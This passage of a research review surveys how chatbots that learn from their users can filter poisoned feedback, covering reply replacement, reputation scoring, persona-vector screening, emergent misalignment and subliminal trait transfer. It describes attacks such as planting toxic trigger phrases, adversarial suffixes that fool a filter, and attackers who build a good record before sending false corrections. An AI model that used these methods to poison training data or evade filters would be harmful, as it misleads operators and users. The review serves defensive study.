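Xu and colleagues trained on bad replies with the *Cringe loss*, a method from 2022. Ordinary training makes each word of an example more likely. The Cringe loss goes through a bad reply one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, it picks another that the model also gave a high probability, and adjusts the weights to favour that alternative. If the bad reply was "That's a stupid question", the model might have given "good" almost as high a probability as "stupid", and training would move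 "good" ahead.

Training against the bad replies instead of discarding them barely changed the reward-model score (90.4% versus 90.3%), but it brought the model's replies closer to the experts'. In the second round, the improved model wrote new replies, the reward model labelled them, and training continued on them as well.

The reward-model scores probably exaggerate the gains. The same reward model labelled the training data and graded the results, so a chatbot could score higher by learning the reward model's mistakes. Overlap with expert replies doesn't have this problem, and it rose by only 1.2 points. But it is a crude measure, because a message can have many good replies.

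### Turning hostile conversations into lessons

Learning from the reward model's labels did not make the small chatbot safer. In the most hostile conversations, the share of its replies that were safe fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. Xu and colleagues then used unsafe replies as extra bad examples for the Cringe loss. That share rose to 64.8%, but the chatbot often became incoherent and its reward-model score fell from 90.4% to 71.3%. The researchers suspected that the model had learned what to avoid in these conversations without seeing enough examples of what to say instead.

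They therefore kept the hostile conversations but replaced the unsafe replies with an offer to change the subject. When the offer was always worded the same way, 99.4% of replies in the most hostile conversations were safe, but the chatbot also made the offer in harmless conversations, and its reward-model score dropped to 39.7%. Xu and colleagues fixed this by writing several versions that mentioned the current topic, and by using the Cringe loss to discourage them in safe conversations. The resulting model was safe 99.6% of the time, and its score was back at 90.4%. However, the classifier that graded these replies had also been used to identify unsafe replies in the training data, so the safety figures partly measure how well the model had learned to produce replies that the classifier labels safe.

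The full-size BlenderBot 3x went through three rounds of labelling and Cringe training. After the first round, Xu and colleagues accepted a label only if its probability was above 80%. They also added rules to catch repeated phrases and missing punctuation, which the reward model had not penalised. This time crowdworkers judged the results, rating 85.3% of the old model's replies as good, and 88.7%, 90.9% and 94.4% of the new model's after the first, second and third rounds. Users of the public website also rated the new model higher, though they rated few replies. Thumbs up rose from 2.12% to 3.47% of replies, and thumbs down fell from 1.63% to 1.40%.

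The crowdworkers' figures are the best evidence that filtering worked, because they don't depend on the filter. They show that the chatbot learned something useful from a mixture of good and bad data. But they come only from safe conversations, so they don't show how the full model behaves with hostile users.

### Discarding compared with replacing

In *Optimus*, Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) more directly compare ways of handling rejected examples. They mixed toxic conversations into ordinary ones, fine-tuned chatbots on the mixture, and measured how often the chatbots gave toxic replies to toxic messages. In one dataset, 2,200 of 22,000 examples were toxic in ways that are hard to recognise. In these examples, the reply agreed with a toxic remark, expressed a stereotype, or ignored signs that the user was in distress.

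One of their filters was Llama-2-Chat, an open model trained to refuse dangerous requests. Cheruvu and colleagues showed it each conversation, asked whether it was safe to write the next turn, and rejected the example if "no" was the more likely answer. They compared this with OpenAI's public moderation service. When they fine-tuned another copy of Llama-2-Chat on the filtered data, its replies were toxic at these rates:

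| Treatment of rejected examples | Llama-2-Chat filter | OpenAI moderation filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Discard them | 44.1% | 53.0% |
| Replace the toxic replies with safe ones | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| Replace them, then train against the originals with DPO | 3.2% | 9.7% |

Fine-tuning on clean data alone gave a rate of 13.1%. The true rates are probably all higher, because the classifier that graded the replies catches only about 60% of toxic ones.

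Replacing the replies helped far more than switching to the better filter. One likely reason is that even a good filter misses many examples. If it catches 90% of 2,200 toxic examples, 220 remain, and the experiments by Hillel and by Souly produced lasting changes with about that many. Discarding the other 1,980 does nothing to counteract those 220, whereas replacing their replies gives the model 1,980 demonstrations of how to respond when a conversation becomes toxic.

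The filters also missed some kinds of example much more often than others. OpenAI's service caught 84% of the stereotyped opinions but only 37% of the replies that ignored a user in distress. Google's Perspective API, another moderation service, caught 20% of those replies. Replacement and DPO made up for much of this, but not all. When Cheruvu and colleagues artificially reduced their filter's detection rate to 15% for replies that agreed with toxic remarks, the largest group, the chatbot was still toxic 46% of the time. Their claim that the method tolerates extreme bias in the filter seems overstated for that case.

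Cheruvu and colleagues also tested StarDSS, a form of down-weighting that scores a reply piece by piece so that the model learns less from the unsafe parts. The toxicity rate was 54.3%, and one of the training runs failed to converge. This is weak evidence against down-weighting in general, because they were testing a competitor's method and blamed the poor result on the particular safety model that scored the pieces.

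Their last experiment most closely resembles a chatbot that learns from its users. They retrained a chatbot, based on the small model BART, on its recent conversations, while attackers posing as ordinary users tried to plant a trigger phrase that would make it toxic. The attackers designed their messages to get past filters. Without a defence, the chatbot gave toxic replies to the trigger 62% of the time. An earlier filter reduced this to 16%, and the full Optimus method reduced it to almost zero. This is a strong result for toxicity, which a model can often recognise from the text, but lies are harder to recognise that way.

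### Follow-up messages

Other systems, like OpenClaw-RL, learn from users' follow-up messages. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta and Johns Hopkins University studied WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. In about 27% of users' messages, the user tried an earlier request again, adding a clarification or saying what was wrong. After the fifth turn of a conversation, users did this in 83% of their messages.

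Jin and colleagues' method, RLHI, has a model rewrite its earlier reply using the user's next message, then uses DPO to train the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. Because some users give bad advice, the researchers discarded any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original, and applied a second filter for overall quality.

Most of RLHI's improvement depended on the filtering. With it, RLHI improved Llama-3.1-8B by 23.4 points in a test that simulated individual users' preferences and by 17.7 points on standard benchmarks, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Jin and colleagues say the unfiltered data contained poor prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. Nobody had organised an attack, so ordinary use produced enough bad data to remove most of the benefit.

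The reward model in the first filter also reads a summary of the user's preferences, which a model writes from their past conversations. This makes sense for a personal assistant, but it lets users influence how the filter judges their own feedback. If a user has spent weeks asking for praise, the filter may accept a rewrite because it is more flattering. An operator that wants to turn this feedback into shared lessons would probably need a filter that ignores the user's preferences.

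The same paper includes a test in which the feedback gave a filter very little to check. Simulated users told the model which step of a mathematical solution seemed wrong, but not how to correct it. Training the model on its own revisions raised its average score on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The simulated users pointed only to errors that human annotators had already found, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when users complain about correct steps.

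### Purchases as a check on opinions

In online shopping, an operator can check what users did as well as what they wrote. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao et al., 2026) describes LOFA, a system that learns from the logs of Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. LOFA starts with sessions that ended in a purchase and rewards the model for ranking the purchased product near the top of its recommendations.

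LOFA then uses another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to sort the follow-up messages into five types. The assistant can learn from four of them: explicit criticism, requirements it should have inferred, plain rejections and comparisons between products. LOFA discards the fifth type, in which the user changes the subject or gives up. For the rest, LOFA gives a copy of the assistant the earlier reply and the user's reaction to it. Training moves the assistant's word-by-word predictions towards those of this better-informed copy.

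Zhang and colleagues tested LOFA on Qwen3-8B. Learning from purchases raised the share of sessions in which the bought product came first from 27% to 41%, and adding the follow-up messages raised it to 42%. The messages helped more with the assistant's answers. With both sources, the share of users' complaints that its new replies resolved rose from 55% to 60%, and purchases alone accounted for about two of those five points. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the replies resolved the complaints, and it had also sorted the messages for training.

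A purchase is harder to fake than a thumbs up because it costs money, although a seller might pay to have its own product recommended. It is also limited evidence of quality, since people regret many purchases. LOFA's message filter removes uninformative messages but doesn't address dishonesty, and a false but specific complaint would look very informative. Most conversations lack anything like a purchase, so a filter for them has to use evidence from the text or the model.

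### Screening for a change of character

Instead of asking whether a reply is acceptable, an operator can ask how training on it would change the model. As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers have found directions in these numbers that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy, and call them *persona vectors*. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed using them to screen training data in 2025. For a prompt x, they compared the reply in the training data, y, with the reply that the model would currently give, y′:

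projection difference = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here v is the persona vector and a(x, y) is the model's activations when it processes the prompt with that reply. The dot product measures how far the difference points in the direction of the trait. A high value for sycophancy means the training reply is more sycophantic than the model's own, so training on it should make the model more sycophantic. A version that needs less compute leaves out the model's own reply and measures only v · a(x, y).

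Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tested both versions on datasets in which half the examples were bad. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured the trait again. The faster version took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while influence functions, an established way of estimating how each training example affects a model, took over 19 minutes. Both versions were good at finding bad medical advice and misaligned opinions that would make a model malicious. They were much less reliable with wrong answers to school maths problems, which don't look malicious even if training on many of them makes a model malicious. The faster version sometimes failed entirely on these.

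Kowal and colleagues also tried the method on OpenAssistant Conversations, a public collection written by volunteers, 2–3% of which is toxic. Training a base model on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its malice score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When they trained on only the 5% of the data that the faster version ranked safest, the model still scored 67 for following instructions, and its malice score was 0.8. An operator that discarded 95% of its users' conversations would probably lose something, and a test of following instructions would not show whether the model had missed useful facts or corrections.

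This kind of screening requires access to the model's activations and a list of traits chosen in advance. An operator who looks only for malice and sycophancy could miss data that makes the model careless.

### Plausible falsehoods and emergent misalignment

A polite, well-written falsehood can pass every filter described so far. For example, a correction that recommends butter for burns isn't toxic. A reward model trained on people's ratings may give it a high score if enough people believe the remedy works, and a persona vector for malice may not activate if the person who wrote it is trying to help.

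Training a chatbot on bad advice can also make it behave badly on unrelated topics. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant gave the user insecure code without mentioning it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*. They also describe experiments by other researchers in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

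The text of a reply isn't enough to predict whether training on it will cause broad misalignment. In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues trained the model on the same insecure code, but the users in the examples had asked for it, for instance for teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. They suspect that the model learns from the apparent intention behind the code, so a filter would have to consider the request and the reply together. In another experiment, they trained models on examples that were mostly lists of numbers, written by a model that had been told to be evil. Some of the numbers, such as 666, had unpleasant associations. The trained models also gave misaligned answers, especially to questions in a format similar to the training data.

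Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned. The datasets consisted entirely of bad examples, whereas a chatbot's users are usually mostly honest.

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, measured how well a reader can predict such effects. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and recorded which of 16 kinds of misbehaviour increased. They then asked other models to predict these increases from samples of the data. They scored the predictions with AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65. A system that combined a careful reading of the data with statistics from earlier training runs scored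 0.80.

Chen and colleagues used this system to help a filter clean 1,000 conversations from the public UltraChat dataset, all of which had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter for fine-tuning. On multiple-choice questions, the four models trained on the cleaned data became less misaligned than when trained on unfiltered data, and did at least as well as when trained on data filtered by an ordinary classifier. The benefit was much less clear in open-ended conversations, where a score for misaligned behaviour rose by 0.09 with their filter and by 0.13 with none, and the error bars overlapped.

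Operators can't rely on correcting the damage afterwards either. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when the researchers added coding instructions that resembled the original bad data, it again gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions.

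### Harmless text that carries a trait

Subliminal learning is even harder for filters to catch, because the text may contain nothing objectionable. The lists of numbers that made Qwen3-8B speak German in Clarke's experiments are an example. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) shows the same effect in ordinary prose. A model that favoured a particular animal paraphrased other text, and strict checks confirmed that the paraphrases were faithful. A model trained on them still picked up the preference. The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text was about something else, and by 18.1 points when the text explicitly contradicted it.

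Stronger filters have not helped much. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), a model learned a preference for destructive actions, such as deleting files, from records of another agent's work that had already been filtered by keyword. A language model then checked all 1,200 records and found only one more to remove. After this extra check, the preference passed on at least as strongly (41.8%, compared with 35.5% before), though results varied widely between runs. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used the same kind of word-by-word training from a teacher as LOFA, but with a misaligned teacher. A judge removed 15–20% of the learner's own attempts as misaligned or incoherent. After three passes through the data, the learner was as misaligned as it was without the filter.

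How far this threatens chatbots that learn from their users depends on who wrote the training text. Text that people type themselves should be fairly safe, because it doesn't come from a model with the same starting weights. The chatbot's own replies are riskier. A user could instruct the chatbot to despise its customers and then have it write thousands of harmless-looking lists. If the operator removed the instruction and trained the chatbot on the lists, it might still learn the contempt. The effect may also depend on the training method. Experiments on open models in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) associate it with low-rank training, a cheap and popular way of fine-tuning that changes a model through a relatively small number of extra weights.

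A filter might work better if it used a model's activations instead of the words. *The Balloon Effect* (2026) measured a hidden trait in a model's activations and identified the parts of the text most likely to pass it on. The paper tested 16 traits, but only on two models with three to four billion parameters.

### Filters that share the model's errors

Many of these systems use the same model, or closely related ones, for several jobs. In the hard-to-recognise half of the Optimus experiments, the best filter was Llama-2-Chat with seven billion parameters, the same model that Cheruvu and colleagues were fine-tuning. If a chatbot has learned a falsehood, a filter built from the same model will probably accept examples that repeat it, and may reject true corrections because they contradict it.

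Models also seem to have no special insight into how training will change them. When Chen and colleagues asked the target models to forecast their own misbehaviour from the training data, the models scored 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Chen and colleagues caution that the target models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may just have been bad at the task.

Shared errors also give attackers a target. Cheruvu and colleagues let an attacker with full access to their filter use trial and error to find a string of characters to add to toxic examples so that the filter would accept them. The filter's detection rate fell by 52 points, although the rest of the method still held the chatbot's toxicity to 7.9%. Another attack made the model that wrote the safe replacement replies produce toxic ones about 11% of the time. The chatbot was then toxic 17.3% of the time, more than if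 the operator had fine-tuned it on clean data but much less than the 50% it reached without the defence.

A filter model from a different company should catch some of these errors, but it will catch fewer if both models learned the same popular misconceptions from the same websites. Neither model can determine from one courteous message about burns whether its author is mistaken or lying.

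## Judging a message by its sender's record

*Source reputation* is a weight that the operator gives to a user's input based on that user's record. If a user who recommends butter for burns has also wrongly "corrected" the chatbot on a drug dose, an election result and the boiling point of alcohol, the operator has a good reason to ignore the advice about burns. The operator might give a user with a bad record no influence on training, or might just check their messages more strictly.

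Judging a message by its sender's record works if people who give bad input tend to do so repeatedly, because weak evidence then adds up. Suppose an imperfect model disagrees with 20% of an honest user's labels and 70% of a hostile user's. One disagreement multiplies the odds that the user is hostile by only 3.5. Seven disagreements in ten labels multiply the odds by about 340, if the model's errors are independent.

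### SafetyMix

Researchers at Meta tested the idea in August 2022, the month they launched BlenderBot 3. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, built a benchmark called SafetyMix, in which simulated users teach a small classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones. Each user supplies about ten messages and labels each one safe or unsafe. The messages come from crowdworkers, who had written half of them to be hard to classify, such as insults without swear words. The labels depend on the type of user. *Helpers* label everything correctly, and there are several types of *troll*, the literature's name for a user who gives hostile or careless input:

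- Ordinary trolls reverse 80% of their labels.
- Master trolls do the same, but with the hard messages.
- Lazy trolls usually label at random.
- Safe trolls call everything safe, and unsafe trolls call everything unsafe.
- Gaslight trolls send only hard, unsafe messages and call them all safe.

The defences all start with cross-validation. The operator splits the training data into several parts, trains a classifier on all but one, and compares its predictions for the remaining part with the users' labels. The operator repeats this for each part, so that every message gets a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.

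Removal by example discards each message whose label disagrees with the prediction. Removal by user discards every message from a user whose labels disagree too often. The combined method removes the worst users, then removes suspicious examples from the rest. Ju and colleagues also tried a softer score that combines evidence about a message with evidence about its sender.

They trained on 200 messages at a time, with equal numbers of helpers and trolls, and tested the classifier on 1,000 correctly labelled messages. The table gives its error rate, counting safe and unsafe messages equally, so guessing would score 50%:

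| Method | Helpers only | Ordinary | Master | Lazy | Safe | Unsafe | Gaslight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training on everything | 4% | 31% | 29% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 21% |
| Remove examples | 5% | 19% | 18% | 8% | 20% | 21% | 31% |
| Remove users | 6% | 23% | 23% | 13% | 20% | 21% | 38% |
| Remove users and examples | 5% | 12% | 11% | 8% | 10% | 10% | 28% |
| Soft score | 4% | 15% | 14% | 9% | 17% | 21% | 30% |
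| Perfect removal of wrong labels | 4% | 8% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, the combined method eliminated most of the avoidable error. Removing whole users did worse than removing individual examples, because an ordinary troll still labels one message in five correctly and the classifier had little data to spare. The combined method found 83% of the ordinary trolls' wrong labels, but only 54% of the examples it removed were mislabeled.

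Against gaslight trolls, every removal method made the classifier worse than if it had trained on everything. Ju and colleagues suggest this happened partly because the training data contained no correctly labelled examples of these hard, unsafe messages. The classifiers that checked the labels had also learned from the trolls, so they had little basis for disagreeing with the trolls' labels. Only 29% of the messages that removal by example discarded had wrong labels.

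Removal by user discarded 63% of the gaslight trolls' messages and nothing from anyone else. Yet it had the highest error rate, 38%, while removing all of the trolls' messages would have reduced the rate to 5%. Ju and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. I expect the results to be sensitive to a few bad decisions because each run had only about 20 users, but that may not be the whole explanation.

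### Combining a message with its sender's record

The soft score is the easiest way to see how a reputation changes the decision about a message:

score = α × (the message's own score) + (1 − α) × (the average score of the user's other messages)

A message's own score is the probability that the classifier gives to the sender's label. If the classifier gives a message an 80% chance of being unsafe, the message scores 0.8 when its sender labels it unsafe and 0.2 when the sender labels it safe. The operator chooses α, which sets how much the message's own score counts, and discards messages that score below a threshold.

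With α at 0.5, a message that scores 0.8 on its own gets a combined score of 0.5 if the user's other messages average 0.2, and 0.85 if they average 0.9. A threshold of 0.7 would reject the first and accept the second, although the messages look equally good. The user with the bad record couldn't pass this threshold even with a perfect message, which would get a combined score of only 0.6.

At α = 1, the user's record doesn't count and the method becomes removal by example. Ju and colleagues write that this happens at α = 0, but by their own formula, a message at α = 0 is judged entirely by the user's other messages. They probably reversed the two weights in either the formula or the text.

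They also tried the soft score on 527 messages real people had sent to BlenderBot 3, using crowdworkers' majority votes to decide which messages were bad. At several values of α, taking the user's other messages into account identified bad messages more accurately than judging each one alone. This is useful evidence that real trolls send bad messages repeatedly. However, they measured only detection and did not train a chatbot on the remaining messages. In a later, more direct test on the ratings used to train BlenderBot 3x, removing users who disagreed with the model too often produced only a small gain.

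The users of BlenderBot 3 had not labelled their messages, so the method treated every message as if its sender had called it safe. The gaslight trolls had presented the same problem, but this time the messages were scored by an existing safety classifier, trained on other data that the trolls could not influence. A sender's record depends on what the operator uses to judge each message, and in SafetyMix the model used for this was trained partly on the trolls' own data.

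### When most users are trolls

If more than half the labels are wrong, cross-validation can give honest users bad records, because the classifier learns the trolls' labels and its predictions then conflict with the honest users' labels. In *Learning to love diligent trolls*, Ilagan (2023) proposed a method that can still work in this case, using a statistical technique called latent class analysis.

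Several users label each message, and the method uses only their labels, not the text. It assumes that the messages fall into two groups, A and B, and that each user has a fixed probability, for each group, of labeling a message "safe". It starts with a guess at these probabilities, uses them to estimate which group each message belongs to, then uses those estimates to update the probabilities. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates stabilize.

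Suppose this process has found that 70% of messages belong to group A. User 1 says "safe" to 91% of the messages in A and 14% of those in B. User 2 does roughly the opposite, and says "unsafe" to 65% of A and 27% of B. If User 1 calls a new message safe, the probability that it belongs to A is

0.7 × 0.91 / (0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.14) = 94%.

If User 2 then calls it unsafe, the probability rises to 97%. If A is the safe group, User 2 is a troll whose attempt to mislead the system has raised the probability it assigns to the right answer. Ilagan therefore keeps such trolls' labels instead of removing them.

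Ilagan tested this with 50 simulated users and 200 messages. Five users labelled each message. The method did very well when 90% of users were trolls who reversed 95% of their labels, because a user who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right. It did badly, sometimes worse than a simple majority vote, when the same number of trolls labelled at random. Random labels contain no information, and with 45 trolls among 50 users, about 58% of messages would have received no label from a helper.

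The method can sort the messages into two groups but can't tell which group is safe, because swapping the groups' names would relabel every helper as a troll and fit the data equally well. Ilagan assumes that the larger group is safe. This is reasonable for a decent chatbot's own replies, but it could fail in a small batch or if trolls flood the system with abuse, and then the method would reverse every label. The corresponding assumption for users' factual corrections, that most of them are true, seems less reliable.

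The method needs several users to judge the same message, which is a practical problem. Each user in Ilagan's experiments labelled 20 messages on average, and some of these would have to come from other people's conversations. The method also cannot estimate the behaviour of someone who gives every message the same label, so it would have to exclude safe trolls and unsafe trolls. Ilagan didn't have the computing resources to compare the method directly with Ju and colleagues' methods.

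### A few trusted examples

An operator could determine which group is safe by having its own staff label a few of the messages. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied the mathematics of a much more general form of this idea in *Learning from Untrusted Data*. They assumed that a fraction α of the data is honest (this α is not the weight in the soft score) and that an adversary can choose the rest.

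When α is a half or less, no method can always find the right answer from the data alone. If half the data point to one answer and half to another, nothing in the data shows which half is honest. But a method may still be able to produce a short list of answers that includes a good one, which Charikar and colleagues call *list-decodable learning*. Dishonest data can't change the result much if they closely resemble the honest data, and if they differ enough to change it a lot, the method can separate them into their own cluster.

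We can then use a small set of verified examples to pick an answer from the list. The number of verified examples needed grows only in proportion to log m, where m is the number of candidates, so doubling the list adds a roughly constant number of examples. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified model*. The verified examples are needed only to distinguish between the candidates already produced from the untrusted data, whereas learning the task from verified examples might take thousands of them.

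The guarantees get weaker as honest data become scarcer. For estimating an average, the error bound grows roughly as 1/√α, where α is the fraction of the data that is honest, so it is about three times as large when 10% of the data are honest as when nearly all are. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier algorithms produced only rough candidates, which also limited what verified examples could achieve, and develops algorithms that produce more accurate candidates. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) gives a guarantee for crowdsourced labels when most workers are adversarial, but only for learning a simple threshold rule.

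None of this proves that a chatbot can learn safely when most of its users lie. The main results of Charikar and colleagues apply to convex problems, and training a language model isn't one. Charikar and colleagues also assume that the honest data all come from one distribution, whereas users' messages cover countless subjects. If only trolls discuss a certain drug, the chatbot has no honest data about it, and verified examples on other subjects, such as cooking, can't help.

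The attacker must also be unable to add or change the verified examples. Metales and Grabenheinrich (2026), in *Surprise Alone Learns Lies*, built a system that learned from a stream of true and false claims. When a claim contradicted the original model's beliefs, the system accepted it only if it also appeared in a trusted source. As long as the attacker couldn't plant sources, this route admitted legitimate updates and no lies. When the attacker planted matching sources for 30% of the lies, the system did worse than a model that judged the claims without this route. An operator that trusts Wikipedia would therefore also trust anyone who can keep an edit there for long enough.

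### Records for thumbs and comparisons

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) scores people's reliability to decide whose preferences a chatbot should learn. It uses datasets in which several people compared the same pairs of replies. The right answer for each pair can be the first reply, the second reply or a tie, and for each of these cases the method estimates how often a person gives each of the three answers. It estimates these probabilities together with the right answers, as in latent class analysis. A person's reliability score is their average probability of being correct across the three cases.

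DPO then learns more from a comparison if reliable people agree on it. The main version of the formula gives a unanimous vote a weight of about 0.88 and a three-to-two vote among equally reliable people about 0.51. On a benchmark of hard questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers beat an older GPT-4 model's 46.6% of the time with the full method, up from 43.7% with ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit came from working out the right answers. The weights alone gave 42.5%, slightly worse than ordinary DPO. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the full method scored 77.1%, down from 78.2%.

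These annotators were not trolls, and their judgments overlapped much more than those of ordinary chatbot users, who usually see replies that nobody else will rate. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, found a way to do without the overlap. Their system sometimes shows a user two replies, one from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and records which the user chooses. An attentive user should choose the stronger model's reply more often. They write this as

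probability of choosing the stronger model = ½ + η(μ − ½).

Here μ is how often careful readers prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1 (fully attentive). If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user who chooses at random will do so about 25 times. The operator can estimate μ by having experts judge a few dozen pairs, another use for a small amount of trusted data.

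Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 choices each, using a reward model to decide what an attentive user would choose. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the choices. With μ at 0.74, the trained model's replies beat the original's 60% of the time if it learned from everyone and 64% if it learned only from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive. Filtering by the users' true attentiveness would have given 67%. When both replies came from the same model, the choices carried no information about attentiveness, and the filter didn't help.

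This system is designed to find careless users. It would also exclude someone who sabotages every comparison, because that person would choose the stronger model less than half the time. But someone who chooses honestly on nearly every topic and lies only about one company's shares would have an excellent record. The model assumes each user is equally attentive to every question, although Cai and Li suggest letting attentiveness vary.

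### Labels that tell a model where text came from

An operator could label each training example with its source and let the model learn which sources to trust, instead of calculating a reputation separately. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2023) found some evidence that this can work.

Researchers gave historical figures random aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of the aliases and questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with the first tag always matched the answers, so if one said xyz was Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions with the second tag never matched. The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new aliases, some with each tag, without any questions.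 When they asked it about the new aliases, it had learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, even though all the new definitions were correct.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) offers an explanation: the model may infer that a source is reliable because this would account for the answers in its training data. The effect was small but grew with model size, and it disappeared when the alias came after the person's name in the definition. The researchers couldn't explain why the model, when asked directly who an alias stood for, did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one.

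Labels can also help in pretraining. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which adding each page's web domain to the start of its text made pretraining 33% faster. It also describes one in which labels helped only if the prompt was long enough. Each web domain has many pages, but a chatbot with a separate label for every user would have very few examples of most labels to learn from. An operator would probably have to label groups instead, such as new accounts or verified nurses. *DebugLM* (2026) uses a small, fixed set of labels for whole datasets, and trains the model to name the dataset behind a response when a special marker is present. This could help an operator trace a bad lesson to a group of users, but not to one person.

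Newer studies give reason to doubt that a model will automatically discount a dubious source. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic documents that presented false claims as true, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model often applied the claims in other tasks, and how credible the documents looked made little difference. This doesn't contradict the experiment with aliases, because looking credible isn't the same as having a record of being right.

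Models are also poor at using source reliability when they read a claim in a prompt. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, including GPT-5, questions with numerical answers, then told them that a particular news outlet had given a different number. The models were close to chance at changing their answers more for reliable outlets than for unreliable ones. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models were no better at this, but asking a model to rate the source's reliability first helped.

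Stating a source's record outright may not be enough either. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), two models answered multiple-choice questions after reading a prediction from a source that the prompt described as correct 0% of the time. That description is a reason to rule out the predicted answer, but both models became more likely to choose it.

A label that is always right in training is also dangerous, because models can learn to follow it even when it is wrong. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, fine-tuned three models on multiple-choice questions in which the words "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the label to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97–100% of the time. Without any label, the models still answered 72–78% of questions correctly on average, so a test without labels would have missed the problem. A nonsense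 word, "Florp", had as strong an effect as "Reward". In one follow-up test, a model trained with "Reward" chose a wrong option 91% of the time when a high star rating appeared beside it.

An operator who labels accurate corrections "trusted user" might teach the chatbot to believe any message with that label, including one from an attacker who typed the words themselves. Telling the model to ignore the label didn't help in Jia and Wu's tests. It would be safer to use reputations to choose and weight the training data, and keep them out of the text the model reads.

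### New accounts

A new user has no record, and a short record is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had labelled very few examples, so the scores were unstable and didn't show that these people were careless. In Cai and Li's system, a fully attentive user making ten choices would pick the stronger model about seven times on average and a random clicker five times, so the random clicker could easily score higher by luck.

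An operator can give each newcomer an imaginary record that real messages gradually outweigh. For example, a user might start as if they had already sent eight good messages and two bad ones, for a score of 0.8. Three bad messages would lower the score to 8/13, or about 0.62. The same three messages would barely lower the score of someone who had already sent a hundred good ones.

It is hard to choose a starting score for new accounts. If it is high, an attacker can abandon an account as soon as its score falls and open another. If it is low, the chatbot learns little from new users, such as a doctor who signed up to correct its advice on burns. A high starting score is even more dangerous when one person runs many accounts (Sybil accounts), and estimating each account's honesty more accurately won't solve that problem.

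### Attackers who earn trust first

A patient attacker can build a good record before sending false corrections. Suppose the attacker has sent 100 messages that average 0.9, and α is 0.5. Under the soft score, a false correction that scores 0.3 on its own will get 0.6, enough to pass a threshold of 0.5. If the attacker then sends 20 messages that score 0.1 each, the account's average will still be about 0.77. Building the record takes little effort, since anyone can ask for recipes and upvote the decent ones.

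Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks chatbots by users' votes, has had to deal with this kind of camouflage. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that the site identified users by their internet addresses and compared each user's ratings with the historical pattern to find anomalies. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) examines attackers who want to promote one chatbot. Attackers who always vote for a tie when that chatbot isn't in the contest are easy to detect because their votes are repetitive, but they can evade the check by voting at random in those contests. The paper tests further defences and concludes that thorough protection is difficult.

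Giving more weight to recent messages makes an old reputation less valuable, so an attacker has to keep behaving well. But an honest expert who returns after six months also has to earn trust again. Keeping a separate record for each subject would stop an attacker from using good recipes to gain influence over financial advice. It also makes sense for honest users, since a nurse may know a great deal about burns and very little about tax. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) identifies a basic problem with giving a source a single overall rating, which is that the source's reliability depends on the claim. But separate records are shorter, which brings back the difficulty with new accounts.

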